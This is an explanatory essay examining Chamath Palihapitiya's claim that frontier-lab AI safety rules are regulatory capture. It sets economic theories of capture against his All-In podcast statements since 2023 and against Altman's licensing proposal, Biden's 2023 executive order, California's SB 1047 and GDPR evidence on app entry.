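# Chamath Palihapitiya on AI Regulation and Regulatory Capture

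## What regulatory capture means

Chamath Palihapitiya is a venture capitalist who founded the investment firm Social Capital and co-hosts All-In, a weekly podcast on business and technology. He argues that the safety rules large AI companies support would entrench those companies and shut out startups and open models. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Chamath reads Anthropic's AI safety case as a competitive moat play* (2026) reports that in September 2026 he accused Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, of making a case "to stop open source and concentrate enormous technological and economic power with Anthropic".

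Palihapitiya alleges regulatory capture, the term economists and political scientists use when an industry steers its own regulation away from the public interest and towards itself. Captured rules can favour an industry in several ways. His allegation concerns a barrier to entry, which is a cost or legal requirement that makes it harder for new firms to compete with incumbents, the firms already established in a market. In AI the incumbents are mainly OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, which are all frontier labs, meaning companies that train the most capable models.

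### What an industry wants from the state

In *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), the Chicago economist George Stigler argued that "as a rule, regulation is acquired by the industry", which has it designed and run mainly for its own benefit. Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, “The Theory of Economic Regulation”* that he never used the phrase "regulatory capture" in the article, but it became the standard reference for the idea.

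Stigler starts with the state's power to coerce. An industry can ask the state for four things: money, control over the entry of new rivals, measures that hurt substitutes or help complementary products, and price-fixing. A cash subsidy attracts newcomers who claim a share of it. Stigler's example is the American quota on oil imports, which by his figures cost consumers $5 billion a year when $2.5 billion in cash would have suited the industry equally well. He argues that refiners preferred the quota because they would have had to share the cash with every new refinery. He therefore expects any industry with enough political power to try to control entry.

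His examples included the Civil Aeronautics Board, which regulated American airlines and had not let a single new trunk carrier start since Congress created the board in 1938. Texas and Louisiana set a 7,000-pound payload limit for trucks that served two or more railway stations, and so competed with the railways, but allowed 14,000 pounds for trucks that served only one. Voters put up with such rules because each voter loses little and would have to spend time finding out about the loss. The industry gains a lot and can offer a political party votes and money.

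Two parts of the article don't match its reputation. Stigler thought small firms would do better in politics than in the market, since they have votes and legislators too. The original oil quotas, for example, gave the smallest refiners 11.4 percent of their daily input and the largest only 3.8 percent. This helps existing small firms, but startups that haven't been founded yet can't lobby. His statistics were also weak. When he tried to predict when American states began to license eleven occupations, more than half of his coefficients were not statistically significant, and he conceded that the results were "not robust". A fiftieth-anniversary essay in ProMarket lists overclaiming as the article's first weakness and gives the famous line as the main example. Sam Peltzman, who extended the theory, holds a less absolutist version of it, according to Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler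 on Regulation* (2022).

### What counts as proof

Stigler told researchers to infer a law's purpose from who gains and who loses by it. Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, reject that method because every rule redistributes income, so anyone who looks for winners will find some. They define capture as occurring when regulation, as written or as applied, moves consistently or repeatedly away from the public interest and towards the industry's, "by the intent and action of the industry itself".

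From this they draw three things that an accuser ought to show:

- **A public interest.** The accuser has to say what the public interest requires in this case, in terms specific enough that evidence or argument could prove the account wrong.
- **A shift.** Policy has to have moved away from that interest and towards the industry's.
- **Intent and action.** The industry has to have pursued the shift, effectively enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of it.

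Evidence of motive or benefit does not satisfy the last requirement. An industry may gain from a rule by coincidence, through a regulator's mistake, or as a by-product of a rule that serves the public well. Carpenter and Moss admit that such a strict standard will miss some real capture, but they accept this because they think false diagnoses are far more common.

Carpenter and Moss apply a strict standard of evidence to a famous letter. In 1892 Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer who soon became US attorney general, advised a railway president against seeking repeal of the law that created the Interstate Commerce Commission, the railways' new regulator. Olney wrote that the commission would come to share the railways' view, and that "the part of wisdom is not to destroy the Commission, but to utilize it". Scholars have quoted the letter ever since as evidence of capture, but Carpenter and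 Moss think it shows only that one interested observer predicted capture. Establishing that capture happened would require examining what the commission did. By the same standard, a technology executive telling a Senate committee that the industry would welcome regulation is not enough to show capture.

Capture also comes in degrees. Under *strong* capture, the public would be better off if the rule were abolished or completely replaced. Under *weak* capture, the industry's influence has reduced the rule's benefit, but the public still gains from having it. The distinction depends on the rule's effect, so even a rule written wholly to please an industry can count as weakly captured if it does more good than harm. Carpenter and Moss suspect that weak capture is fairly common, and they complain that people who find any capture tend to call immediately for abolition.

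Capture can also mean either adding rules or weakening them. Stigler worried about rules that keep competitors out, which Carpenter and Moss call entry-barrier capture. They add *corrosive* capture, in which firms save compliance costs by getting a rule weakened or getting a regulator to stop enforcing it. Most of the plausible cases of recent decades look corrosive to them. In discussing how firms shape the intellectual climate, they suggest this is partly because an industry can unite more easily behind lighter rules, which save every firm money, than behind an entry barrier that helps some firms and hurts others.

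### What people mistake for capture

Many rules burden small firms more than large ones without anyone having planned it. A $1 million safety audit would take 10 percent of the revenue of a company that earns $10 million, but 0.01 percent for one that earns $10 billion. Peltzman's examples, as Conversable Economist reports them, are the requirement that drug makers prove to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that new drugs are safe and effective, and the Dodd-Frank banking reforms of 2010, whose costs led many smaller banks to exit. He allows that such rules may do good on balance and still harm competition. The economists Ann Bartel and Lacy Glenn Thomas went further in 1987, finding that American workplace-safety and environmental rules fell harder on small firms and concluding that regulation had become a "predatory device". Carpenter and Moss cite that conclusion as an example of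 a vast inference from a statistical correlation.

Sometimes, of course, a large firm does want its competitors to bear the cost. Salop and Scheffman (1983), in *Raising Rivals' Costs*, worked out when this pays. Their model has one dominant firm and a fringe of small competitors. The dominant firm picks its output *x* and the intensity *a* of some cost-raising strategy, so as to maximise its profit:

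*px* − *C*(*x*, *a*), where *x* = *D*(*p*) − *S*(*p*, *a*)

Here *p* is the price, *C* the dominant firm's total cost, *D* what buyers demand and *S* what the fringe supplies. The strategy makes each extra unit more expensive for the fringe, so the fringe supplies less and the price rises. If the dominant firm keeps its output constant, its profit rises whenever the price rises by more than its average cost does. Suppose a new product standard adds $1 to the dominant firm's cost per unit and raises the market price by $3. The firm then earns $2 more on every unit, even though no competitor has had to close. A one-off fee doesn't change the cost of the next unit, so it helps the dominant firm only if it drives some small firms out or keeps new ones from starting.

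Salop and Scheffman list product standards and other government regulations as ways to raise rivals' costs, along with boycotts, exclusive contracts and advertising races, which need no regulator. Raising rivals' costs is therefore a business strategy that can work without capture, which happens to public policy. The model explains why an incumbent might lobby for a costly standard, but it leaves out any safety benefit from that standard. Without accounting for that benefit, nobody can tell whether the public lost.

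Mixed motives add to the confusion. Bruce Yandle was executive director of the Federal Trade Commission when he published *Bootleggers and Baptists* in 1983. In an earlier government job, he had tried to talk regulators out of wasteful rules and found that some people in the regulated industries were afraid he would succeed. *Bootleggers and Baptists* explains this with the example of laws that closed bars on Sundays. Baptists supported the laws on moral grounds, while bootleggers supported them because they sold more illegal liquor when the legal bars were shut.

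The two groups want the same law, but they care about different parts of it. In *Bootleggers and Baptists in Retrospect* (1999), Yandle observed that bootleggers want less competition but the same number of customers, so they would not back a ban on *drinking* on Sundays. He therefore looks for self-interest in a law's details, such as exemptions for existing firms or a requirement to use one particular technology. His main example is the 1977 Clean Air Act, which required every new coal-fired power plant to install costly scrubbers even if it burned clean coal. Most environmental groups celebrated, and so did the producers of high-sulphur eastern coal, who would otherwise have lost business to cleaner coal from the West.

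Yandle offers this as a footnote to Stigler and Peltzman, arguing that political success takes both moral appeal and money. This explains how a coalition gets a rule passed, but not whether the rule is good, because a bootlegger's support doesn't prove the Baptist wrong about alcohol. In the AI debate, people disagree even about who the bootleggers and Baptists are, and one company may well be both.

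### Three cases

The first example is a safety certificate that is expensive but works. No company may sell a drug until it has shown that the drug is safe and effective. Small firms struggle with the cost, and Yandle notes that companies with approved drugs benefit when consumer groups defend a cautious FDA. If the certificate keeps enough harmful drugs off the market to justify its cost, policy has not shifted away from the public interest, so there is no capture. If the established companies then lobbied successfully for an additional trial that added years of delay without making drugs safer, that would be weak capture, and the remedy would be to drop the additional trial and keep the certificate.

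Some licences protect only existing firms. The Civil Aeronautics Board could refuse a new airline for reasons unrelated to the safety of its planes, and for decades it let in no new trunk carriers, with no obvious benefit to passengers. Carpenter and Moss think this is probably the American case that comes closest to meeting all three of their requirements, but even here they find the airlines' role hard to prove. If the charge of capture holds, this was strong capture, and abolishing the board, as the United States eventually did, was a sensible response.

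Lobbying can also gut a needed rule. In the 1990s and early 2000s, two federal banking agencies ruled that state mortgage laws did not apply to federal thrifts and national banks. Carpenter and Moss use these rulings to illustrate how such corrosion can happen. To call the rulings capture, one would have to show that the state laws served borrowers and that the banks worked to escape them. That would be a poor argument for deregulation, since deregulation is what the banks would already have obtained. The remedy would be to restore the protection. Calling something "capture" therefore does not by itself settle whether the rules should be reduced or strengthened.

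### The kinds of rule on offer

Proposals to regulate AI differ in how much power they give a government to block a model or its developer. *Licensing* requires a developer to have government permission to build or release certain models. *Pre-market approval* requires each model to pass an official review before release, as the FDA requires for drugs. A *testing duty* requires the developer to check a model for dangerous abilities, or pay an outsider to do so, but doesn't necessarily let anyone block the model based on the results. A *disclosure duty* requires the developer to publish its safety plans or report accidents. Lawmakers can limit any of these rules to the largest models by setting a compute threshold, an amount of training computation above which the rule applies.

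Stigler's kind of entry control requires a body that can refuse entry, and of these rules only licensing and pre-market approval routinely create one. They are also the hardest to set up. According to Stanford HAI's *The AI Regulatory Alignment Problem*, a brief on the law review article *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem* (Guha, Lawrence and colleagues, 2024), a licensing system would need a dedicated agency and either clear eligibility criteria or standards for testing models before release. At worst, the brief says, licensing could consolidate market power among a handful of well-resourced companies. It says many of the same concerns apply to registration, disclosure and auditing, so a rule that gives no one the power to refuse entry can still favour incumbents through its cost.

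American AI regulation has stayed light. *The Case for Mandatory Pre-Deployment Safety Audits*, a LessWrong post that argues for stricter rules, classifies California's SB 53 as a pure disclosure law, under which nobody can block a release. In June 2026 a presidential order set up a voluntary scheme for frontier labs to share models with federal evaluators. A Hoover Institution paper on AI regulation notes that the order expressly does not authorize mandatory licensing or preclearance.

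### Why nobody can recall an open-weight model

Training an AI model produces a large file of numbers, called parameters or weights. Anyone with the file and enough computing power can run the model. Companies with closed models keep the file on their own servers and sell access to the model. If such a company discovers that its model helps people break into computer systems, it can block those users, change the model or switch it off the same day.

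The developer of an open-weight model publishes the model's weights. Anyone can download them, run the model on their own machines and train it further, including to remove its refusals. (Palihapitiya and most people in this debate say "open source", which strictly means releasing more than the weights.) The developer can take down the download page, but other people keep the copies they already have. It can publish a safer version, but nobody has to install it. It usually does not know who is running the model.

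A rule that looks neutral can affect two developers very differently. A closed lab can comply with an order to withdraw a dangerous model or a duty to monitor users, but an open-weight developer cannot. A regulator worried about open-weight models therefore has to act before release, with the kinds of rules that most resemble Stigler's entry controls. The regulator would have this practical reason to act early even if no incumbent had ever asked for such rules.

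## What Palihapitiya has said about AI rules since 2023

In April 2023 Palihapitiya called for a rule that would apply to AI before its release. He posted on Twitter that anyone who invents a drug needs FDA approval, and that people who invent new modes of air travel or new securities answer to their own regulators. "AI will need such an oversight body," he wrote, and he thought the FDA's approval process was the best model for it. The post drew more than 1.2 million views.

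He made a similar case in *The Case for Big Action to Regulate Artificial Intelligence*, an op-ed for the technology news site The Information. He called regulation "a necessary and proven boundary condition of capitalism" and argued that expert oversight had helped economies grow, even where it came late or worked badly at first. The op-ed is undated but probably appeared in spring 2023. He joined a subscriber call on AI regulation in early May that year, and The Information introduced the panellists as people who had already written about AI for its opinion section.

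Most of what Palihapitiya has said about AI rules since 2023 comes from All-In, the podcast he hosts with three other investors and entrepreneurs: Jason Calacanis, who usually moderates, David Sacks and David Friedberg. The transcripts are machine-made and often don't name the speaker, so a remark can be safely attributed to him only when the exchange makes clear who is talking, such as when another host calls on him. This matters because Sacks made the regulatory capture argument on the show years before Palihapitiya did.

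### The plan he defended in April 2023

On 14 April, All-In's hosts argued over his post in the episode *AutoGPT's massive potential and risk, AI regulation, Bob Lee/SF update* (2023). AutoGPT was a new program that got a language model to break a goal into steps and carry them out with little supervision. Someone had already made a joke version, ChaosGPT, with the goal of destroying humanity. Palihapitiya didn't find it funny, and he thought a person with no technical skill would soon be able to tell such a program to exploit a flaw in Windows and bring down a plane.

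He also thought regulation was inevitable, so the choice was who would do it. He cited Section 230, the 1996 law that shields websites from liability for what their users post, as a warning. Congress had failed to replace it with a law suited to social media, which left elderly Supreme Court justices to work out how it applied. Without a new agency, he predicted, the Commerce Department and the Federal Trade Commission would stretch old laws to cover AI, and the court would again have to decide. He liked the FDA because it hires subject experts, works at arm's length from the president and has several routes to approval that take from days to years.

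Palihapitiya based the mechanism on his time running Facebook's platform for outside developers. By his account, staff there ran submitted code in a sandbox (a closed test environment), watched what it did, and then decided whether to allow it. He wanted the government to make companies that rent out computing power do something similar with AI, under a new body staffed by people with PhDs in the subject.

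Friedberg asked how this could work when anyone can run software anywhere. He said a malicious user would buy their own servers or go to another country instead of renting from Amazon. Palihapitiya replied that people could do whatever they wanted on their own machines, because the check would come when a program ran on a host and acted on the open internet. He said America could block traffic from countries whose oversight it didn't trust. Friedberg thought this would end in monitoring and firewalls across the whole internet.

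Under this answer, a hobbyist could have downloaded an open-weight model and run it at home without asking anyone, but a startup that built an agent on the same model and rented servers for it would have had to wait for approval, just as OpenAI would.

One of Sacks's two objections was that nobody knew what to test for. Drug regulators have the double-blind trial, but a general-purpose agent might be harmless in 99.9 percent of cases and dangerous in the rest, and a reviewer would have to guess at the dangerous ones. Palihapitiya answered that drug companies don't get a ready-made standard either, and have to negotiate with the FDA over what a trial will measure. He bet that the teams at DeepMind and OpenAI would find a systematic way to test a model if they had to agree that it was fine.

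Sacks's other objection was political. He said that software had thrived because a college dropout could start a company without asking permission. Once founders needed approval from Washington, he expected it to go to "the big donors", while a student with an idea as good as Mark Zuckerberg's would not know how to get it. He pointed out that starting a drug company takes hundreds of millions of dollars, and that two guys in a garage don't start one.

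Palihapitiya said drugs are expensive to approve because companies have to test them on hundreds or thousands of people of different ages, sexes and races. He thought an AI agent could run in a sealed copy of the internet and reviewers could judge it within weeks. He admitted that this would mean more friction for "mom and pops", but said the worst outcomes were so bad that "they're worth slowing some folks down".

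So Palihapitiya knew in 2023 that his plan would raise a barrier to entry, and he accepted that for the sake of safety. He answers Sacks fairly well on cost but much less well on influence, because even a cheap two-week test needs somebody to decide who passes, and Sacks expected the donors to influence that person.

### Altman's testimony and Biden's order

A month later, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, appeared before a Senate committee. Understanding AI's *Congress shouldn't rush into regulating AI* reports that he called for a new agency to license the most powerful models. The All-In hosts discussed this on 19 May in *Sam Altman plays chess with regulators, AI's "nuclear" potential, big pharma bundling* (2023). Sacks said that Altman had gone "straight for the end game here, which is regulatory capture". A published summary of the episode says that Palihapitiya supported thoughtful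 oversight and quotes him as saying that this was the first time in modern history that Silicon Valley had been more circumspect about a technology than Wall Street. No transcript has turned up, so it isn't clear whether he responded directly to the charge of regulatory capture.

Palihapitiya would have found that charge awkward to endorse. Five weeks earlier, he had asked for much the same thing as Altman, an agency that could block products before their release, and he didn't run a frontier lab. Sacks could reasonably suspect Altman's motives, but such an agency would have had the same effect on startups whether Altman or Palihapitiya had proposed it.

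Palihapitiya criticized the long executive order on AI that President Biden signed on 30 October 2023. The hosts discussed it a few days later in the All-In episode *Real estate chaos, WeWork bankruptcy, Biden regulates AI, Ukraine's “Cronkite Moment”*. Friedberg, who was moderating, reminded Palihapitiya that he had advocated AI regulation only months before and asked how the order compared. Palihapitiya called it "a little bit of a kitchen sink" and complained about arbitrary requirements. One of these, as he understood it, was that developers report themselves to the government once a model passed a certain number of parameters. He expected the order to look medieval within two or three years.

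His account of how it got that way is interesting. He said that the process had begun in the Senate with the majority leader, Chuck Schumer, and that he had met Schumer and then Schumer's staff. After that it had grown into a much bigger thing, with many people who were trying to do the right thing meeting "very important and very famous people". It seemed to him that anyone who "had the ear of the people writing this" had been able to add something. (He ran two things together here, since the order came from the White House and Schumer was working on legislation.)

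This is a complaint about access, some of which he had enjoyed himself. He was not yet alleging regulatory capture. He named no company that had got what it wanted and no rule that would keep a competitor out. He said he saw a muddle, which is the likely result if everybody gets to add a clause.

A few minutes later, Sacks accused lobbyists and powerful people from big tech of "all clamoring for regulatory capture" to keep out new entrants. He said open-source software would be one of the main targets. In his view, a company like OpenAI, which no longer released its best models openly, would want to "pull up the ladder" before open models gained momentum. He also predicted that so many agencies would write rules that the industry would eventually beg for a single regulator, and software would have its own version of the FDA.

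Palihapitiya then said that the FDA was probably the best model, but he had narrowed the idea since April. He now said that most AI was "just software" and that the government could leave it alone. Only some very specific kinds of business should have to put a product through a sandbox before taking it to market, and he thought it would be easy to define which ones. He didn't list them, so it is unclear how many startups would have to use the sandbox. Few would if the rule covered only AI that controls aircraft, but nearly all would if it covered any general-purpose agent that can use the internet, which is what had frightened him in April.

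### Open models and state laws, 2024 and 2025

Altman appeared on All-In in May 2024, in *In conversation with Sam Altman*. Palihapitiya opened by asking why OpenAI kept its models closed. He was struck by how quickly open developers could catch up. Within weeks of a startup showing off an impressive coding agent called Devin, somebody had published an open version that he considered almost as good. But he asked Altman about a "business decision" and didn't suggest that OpenAI wanted the law to help it stay ahead.

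The moderator raised regulatory capture, telling Altman that critics thought OpenAI had the resources to "cozy up" to politicians and that startups did not. Altman answered that he would be fine with a rule that applied only to models trained on computers costing more than $10 billion, or even $100 billion.

After Altman left, Calacanis asked Palihapitiya for his main takeaway. Palihapitiya thought OpenAI would be one of four major companies in AI. He expected the models to end up roughly equal in quality, and the money to go to whoever built the products and infrastructure around them. In his view, whether a model was open or closed didn't "much matter", because customers would have to pay for the infrastructure anyway. He already expected a handful of companies to dominate, and his explanation did not involve regulation.

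Open models mattered more to Palihapitiya by October 2025, when the hosts discussed the Chinese developer DeepSeek in All-In's *Biggest LBO Ever, SPAC 2.0, Open Source AI Models*. The worry was that such models might contain hidden vulnerabilities. He said security companies, cloud providers and rival model makers were all trying to prove that one another's models were bad in some way. He had just spoken to a security chief at one of the model makers, whose people were "hammering everything" to find a flaw, because a flaw would slow a competitor down. They hadn't found one, which reassured him.

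In 2023 he had wanted government experts to inspect models before release. Now, at least on this point, he was content to let competitors inspect them afterwards. This is probably the closest he came before 2026 to giving a reason for needing less regulation, but it applies only to some risks. A company has a strong reason to announce that a rival's model leaks customers' data, but less reason to announce that the model helps people attack power grids if its own does too.

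Later in the episode, Sacks, by then the White House AI and crypto czar, said that all 50 states had introduced AI bills that year and had together passed 118 laws. He called the prospect of 50 different reporting regimes "a trap for startups". He and Calacanis also brought up SB 1047, the California safety bill that the governor had vetoed in 2024. Palihapitiya didn't comment on the bill in that exchange.

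Palihapitiya told Calacanis that the state laws were "really, really dumb". He wanted a complete moratorium on them while the federal government worked out a single framework, and he doubted that anyone in Sacramento or Little Rock could come up with a better one. His example was the car industry, where California has its own emissions rules alongside the federal ones. He blamed the two sets of rules for pushing most carmakers towards breaking even or losing a lot of money, and asked the others to imagine 50 sets. He gave no figures, and carmakers have also lost money for many other reasons.

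This argument differs from the one about capture, because a patchwork of state laws that makes the whole industry "impotent", as he put it, hurts OpenAI and Google too. Sacks said that startups would suffer, while Palihapitiya talked about productivity and economic growth. Palihapitiya still wanted federal rules of some sort, and he was asking for them from an administration in which Sacks, his co-host, handled AI policy.

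Sacks, meanwhile, continued to allege regulatory capture. In November 2025 he appeared on the podcast of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z). a16z's *David Sacks* (2025) advertises the conversation as exposing "the regulatory capture playbook being pushed by certain AI companies".

### The case he makes in 2026

Palihapitiya made the charge of regulatory capture himself in 2026. In July he warned against restricting open models, and on 21 July he posted that protecting the frontier labs would serve fewer than 5,000 shareholders. His argument resembles Stigler's account, in which a few people gain a lot and many people each lose a little, though he doesn't count the people a safety rule might protect. In August he warned of investment leaving the United States.

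He then focused on Anthropic's Dario Amodei in his posts of 30 August and 12 September. Amodei was the target of that September's accusation about open source and concentrated power. In 2023 Palihapitiya had complained about a crowd of well-connected people whose suggestions added up to a mess, but now he identified a specific company, a motive and a victim.

His 2026 statements amount to an argument that runs roughly like this:

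1. The large labs seek binding safety rules because the rules would give them an advantage over their competitors.
2. Such rules raise barriers to entry for startups and threaten open-weight models.
3. Money will sway the officials who write the rules and apply them.
4. So the rules will serve the incumbents, whatever their stated purpose.

These claims need separate evidence because any of them could be true without the others. Amodei's motives could be entirely selfish, and the rules could still leave startups alone if they applied only to computers of the size Altman mentioned. A rule could also crush startups even if no lab had asked for it. The claim about money has the least support in what Palihapitiya said before 2026. In 2023 he described access, including his own, but a meeting with a senator doesn't prove that the senator has been bought.

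Sacks made almost all of this argument in 2023, and he made part of it against Palihapitiya. He objected to Palihapitiya's FDA for AI by predicting that donors would get their projects approved while a student in a dorm room was shut out. Palihapitiya endorsed an industry-run body in July 2026, but Calacanis and Sacks had both already told him in that April 2023 episode that self-regulation should come first.

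AI has changed a great deal since AutoGPT, and Palihapitiya has partly explained his change of position. He thought that Biden's order was too general and its requirements arbitrary, and that 50 sets of state rules would cripple the industry. Neither objection is a reason to give up on the idea of a federal agency that tests a few dangerous products, and in November 2023 he defended such an agency in the same conversation in which he criticised the order. He may still support one and object only to the broader rules he thinks Anthropic wants. The progress of open models may also have persuaded him that there was now much more to lose.

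None of these statements settles which it is. He doesn't explain in them why his proposed agency would have resisted the donors Sacks warned him about, or say whether he now thinks it wouldn't have. He also doesn't revisit the trade-off he accepted in April 2023, when he thought the worst outcomes were bad enough to justify slowing small companies down. Either he now considers those outcomes less likely, or he considers the delay more harmful.

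## Would safety rules shut out startups and open models?

In 2023 Palihapitiya accepted that oversight would slow small companies down, but by 2026 he was warning that it would shut them out. A rule's effect on small companies depends mostly on who it covers and whether anyone can use it to stop a release.

A fixed compliance cost takes a larger share of a small firm's budget, but an exemption changes who bears it. Suppose compliance costs $2 million a year, or 20 percent of a $10 million budget and 0.2 percent of a $1 billion one. If the rule exempts any model that costs less than $100 million to train, the small firm pays nothing, since it could never afford such a model. The burden falls instead on the next challenger to the leaders. A challenger with a $200 million budget would pay 1 percent of it, five times the share paid by the firm with a $1 billion budget.

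So an exemption protects the smallest startups but leaves the heaviest burden on the company most likely to challenge OpenAI or Anthropic. Still, a 1 percent burden is hardly ruinous. A rule that lets an official delay or refuse a release is a bigger threat to that company, because waiting six months could cost it far more than the paperwork.

### Altman's licence

Altman asked for that second kind of rule in May 2023. Vice's *OpenAI Tells Congress the U.S. Should Create AI 'Licenses'* quotes his written testimony, which suggested "a combination of licensing or registration requirements" for developing and releasing models "above a crucial threshold of capabilities". He was more definite at the hearing, where he proposed "a new agency that licenses any effort above a certain scale of capabilities" and can take the licence away (Justin Hendrix, *Transcript*, 2023). He also wanted safety standards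 and independent audits.

Altman told the senators that the pressure should fall on OpenAI, Google and the few other leading companies. He didn't want to slow down startups or open-source projects, but he thought they would still have to follow some rules because a smaller model can also do great harm. GeekWire's *OpenAI's Sam Altman calls for incredible scrutiny of major AI tech companies* (2023) also reports that he wanted oversight to focus on the few companies able to train the largest models.

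The answer then depends on where the line is drawn, and Altman gave no number. He said an amount of computation would be the easiest line to draw, but he preferred one based on what a model can do. That is probably better for safety but worse for startups, because a small team that finds a cheap way to train a very capable model would stay under a compute threshold but could cross a capability threshold. The Chinese developer DeepSeek, for example, said the final training run for its V3 model, released in December 2024, cost $5.6 million.

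An agency would also have good reason to refuse a licence to an open-weight developer above the licensing threshold, because nobody can recall a published model and revoking the licence later would achieve little. Altman's assurances about open source concern models below the threshold, so they don't address this problem. Of the three measures that the All-In hosts argued over from 2023 on, licensing, which Congress never enacted, gives Palihapitiya's premise the most support.

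### Biden's reporting duty

President Biden's order of October 2023 was much weaker. Section 4.2 of the Federal Register's *Executive Order 14110* (2023) required the Commerce Department to make companies report on the most powerful models they were training or planned to train. Companies had to tell the government how they protected these models' weights from theft and what they had found in red-team tests, in which testers try to make a model do something dangerous. The order did not give anyone the power to block a model's release based on those reports.

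Palihapitiya's complaint about a parameter count was partly right. The order defined a "dual-use foundation model" as one with, among other features, at least tens of billions of parameters and high performance on tasks that pose a serious security risk. But until the Commerce Department wrote more precise criteria, the reporting duty depended on the amount of computation used in training, not the parameter count. It applied to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations (individual calculations), or more than 10²³ if the training data were mainly biological sequences. Companies also had to report very large computing clusters.

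The difference matters for startups because many small firms and universities worked with models of tens of billions of parameters in 2023, and under his reading they would all have had to report. Training runs of 10²⁶ operations, the actual general threshold, were beyond them. Meta later reported that training Llama 3.1 405B, its largest open-weight model of 2024, took about 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations, which is still well below that threshold. The biological threshold was a thousand times lower and could have applied to a specialised startup.

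For open-weight models, the order called only for a study. The Commerce Department's telecommunications agency published it in July 2024 and recommended that the government monitor such models but not restrict them for now. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, according to Arnold & Porter's *New Executive Order Marks a Shift Toward Hands-On AI Oversight* (2026). A rule this narrow and short-lived seems unlikely to have kept many startups out.

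### What SB 1047 required

California's SB 1047 came closer to doing what critics feared. The legislature passed it in August 2024. Under the final text, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), the main duties applied to a new model only if its training took more than 10²⁶ operations and cost more than $100 million at average cloud prices. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Legislature Passes Bills Regulating AI* (2024), that threshold probably didn't cover any large model of the time, though the law firm expected it to cover the next generation.

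The developer of a covered model would have had to write a safety protocol before training began, publish a redacted copy, test the model before release and report safety incidents within 72 hours. From 2026 it would also have needed a yearly outside audit. It could not have released a model that posed an unreasonable risk of causing or materially enabling a "critical harm", such as mass deaths from a biological weapon or $500 million of damage from a cyberattack on infrastructure. No agency would have issued licences, but the state's attorney general could have sued and asked a court for an injunction.

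A startup that fine-tuned someone else's covered model, meaning it trained the model further on new data, became a "developer" only if it used at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations and spent more than $10 million doing so. A company that spent $500,000 adapting an open model to read medical records had no obligations under these provisions. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Guide to SB 1047*, a sympathetic reading of the whole bill, lists these spending limits first among the things readers should know.

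The shutdown duty particularly alarmed open-source developers. Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist and startup founder, argued in Fortune in August 2024 that people would hesitate to build on open programs if they feared someone might delete those programs. The bill as passed defined a "full shutdown" as ending a covered model's training and stopping any copies "controlled by" the developer. This requirement did not cover copies on other people's machines, so it would not have taken a model away from anyone who had downloaded it.

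The bill also required companies that rent out computing clusters to record the identity of any customer who used enough computation to train a covered model, ask whether the customer meant to train one, and be able to shut down that customer's machines. Palihapitiya had defended a broader version of this idea in April 2023, when he wanted hosting companies to check AI agents before they ran.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024, and his main objection was almost the opposite of the capture argument. In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) objected that the bill covered only the most expensive models, which he thought could give the public a false sense of security because smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. He also objected to applying strict standards to even the most basic uses of a large model. A law that addressed his first objection would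 cover more startups than SB 1047 did.

### How an open-weight developer could still lose

Even with the exemptions, safety rules could restrict open models more than closed ones. Suppose two companies each spend $150 million training equally capable models. One sells access and keeps the weights private, while the other wants to publish them. SB 1047 would have required both to consider what people might do with the model after changing it, including by removing its safeguards. Only the first company could block such changes after release, so the second would have had to predict them. The bill might therefore have allowed a company to sell access to a model but not to publish its weights.

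Li objected in the article to holding the original developer responsible for other people's misuse. The objection had some merit, because the bill voided contract terms that shifted liability onto users in exchange for access, so an open-weight developer could not use its licence to transfer the risk to whoever modified the model. The developer also had to take reasonable care that harmful acts by its model, or by modified versions, could be traced back to those models, which is difficult when a model runs on a stranger's computer.

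If such duties persuaded a company like Meta to stop publishing its best models, startups would suffer even if they broke no rules. They would have to rent a model from a closed lab, on that lab's terms, and perhaps compete with that lab as well. A $10 million exemption for fine-tuning would help them little if they had no good open models left to fine-tune.

The drafters did build in some answers:

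- The main duty was to take reasonable care, and a court would have compared the developer's safety protocol with those of others who made similarly powerful models.
- A harm did not count if it came from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere, or if the developer's work had not caused or materially enabled it.
- For a violation that led to harm or an imminent threat, the civil penalty was at most 10 percent of the cost of the training computation the first time and 30 percent after that. On a $150 million model those limits are $15 million and $45 million, though the attorney general could seek damages as well.
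- Anyone who spent enough on fine-tuning to count as a developer took on duties of their own.

These answers address much of the fear about freak lawsuits. They are less reassuring about the decision to release a model, because "unreasonable risk" had no settled meaning for AI and the first company to learn what it meant would have learned in court. The drafting was also untidy. The definition of a derivative listed fine-tuned copies only if the fine-tuning had cost more than $10 million, but the developer's tests had to cover every kind of modification. A cautious lawyer would probably have told an open-weight developer to assume the strictest reading applied.

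Some of this disadvantage to open developers is justified. If a model really could help somebody kill thousands of people, publishing it is more dangerous than selling monitored access to it, and the law should account for that difference. The complaint is much stronger when the danger is speculative, because the rule would then certainly burden open developers but might not prevent any harm.

Critics also worried that a threshold fixed in 2024 would become outdated. A threshold that counts only operations covers more firms as computing gets cheaper. If the price of computation halved every two years, a run that cost $100 million today would cost $25 million in four years and still count as "frontier". SB 1047 avoided this by also setting a minimum cost of $100 million. A state agency was to revise the number of operations every year from 2027, but the minimum cost was in the statute and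 rose with inflation, so officials could not have lowered it to cover a cheaper model. This left the gap Newsom pointed out, since a model that cost less than the minimum could still be dangerous.

### What happened under other rules

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), a privacy law that took effect in May 2018, offers some evidence on how regulation affects new firms. Janssen, Kesler and colleagues (2022), in *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps*, tracked 4.1 million apps on the Google Play store from 2016 to 2019. About a third of apps left the store after the law took effect, and the number of new apps entering fell by half in the following quarters. Using a model of how users choose apps and developers decide to enter the market, the researchers estimated that the law would reduce app use and the benefit to consumers by about a third each in the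 long run.

Developers can't tell in advance which apps will succeed, so when half as many people try, some successful apps are lost along with the junk. The study's main weakness is that it relies largely on comparing the store before and after the law, and Google may have removed some apps for its own reasons. The estimates also leave out whatever people gained in privacy.

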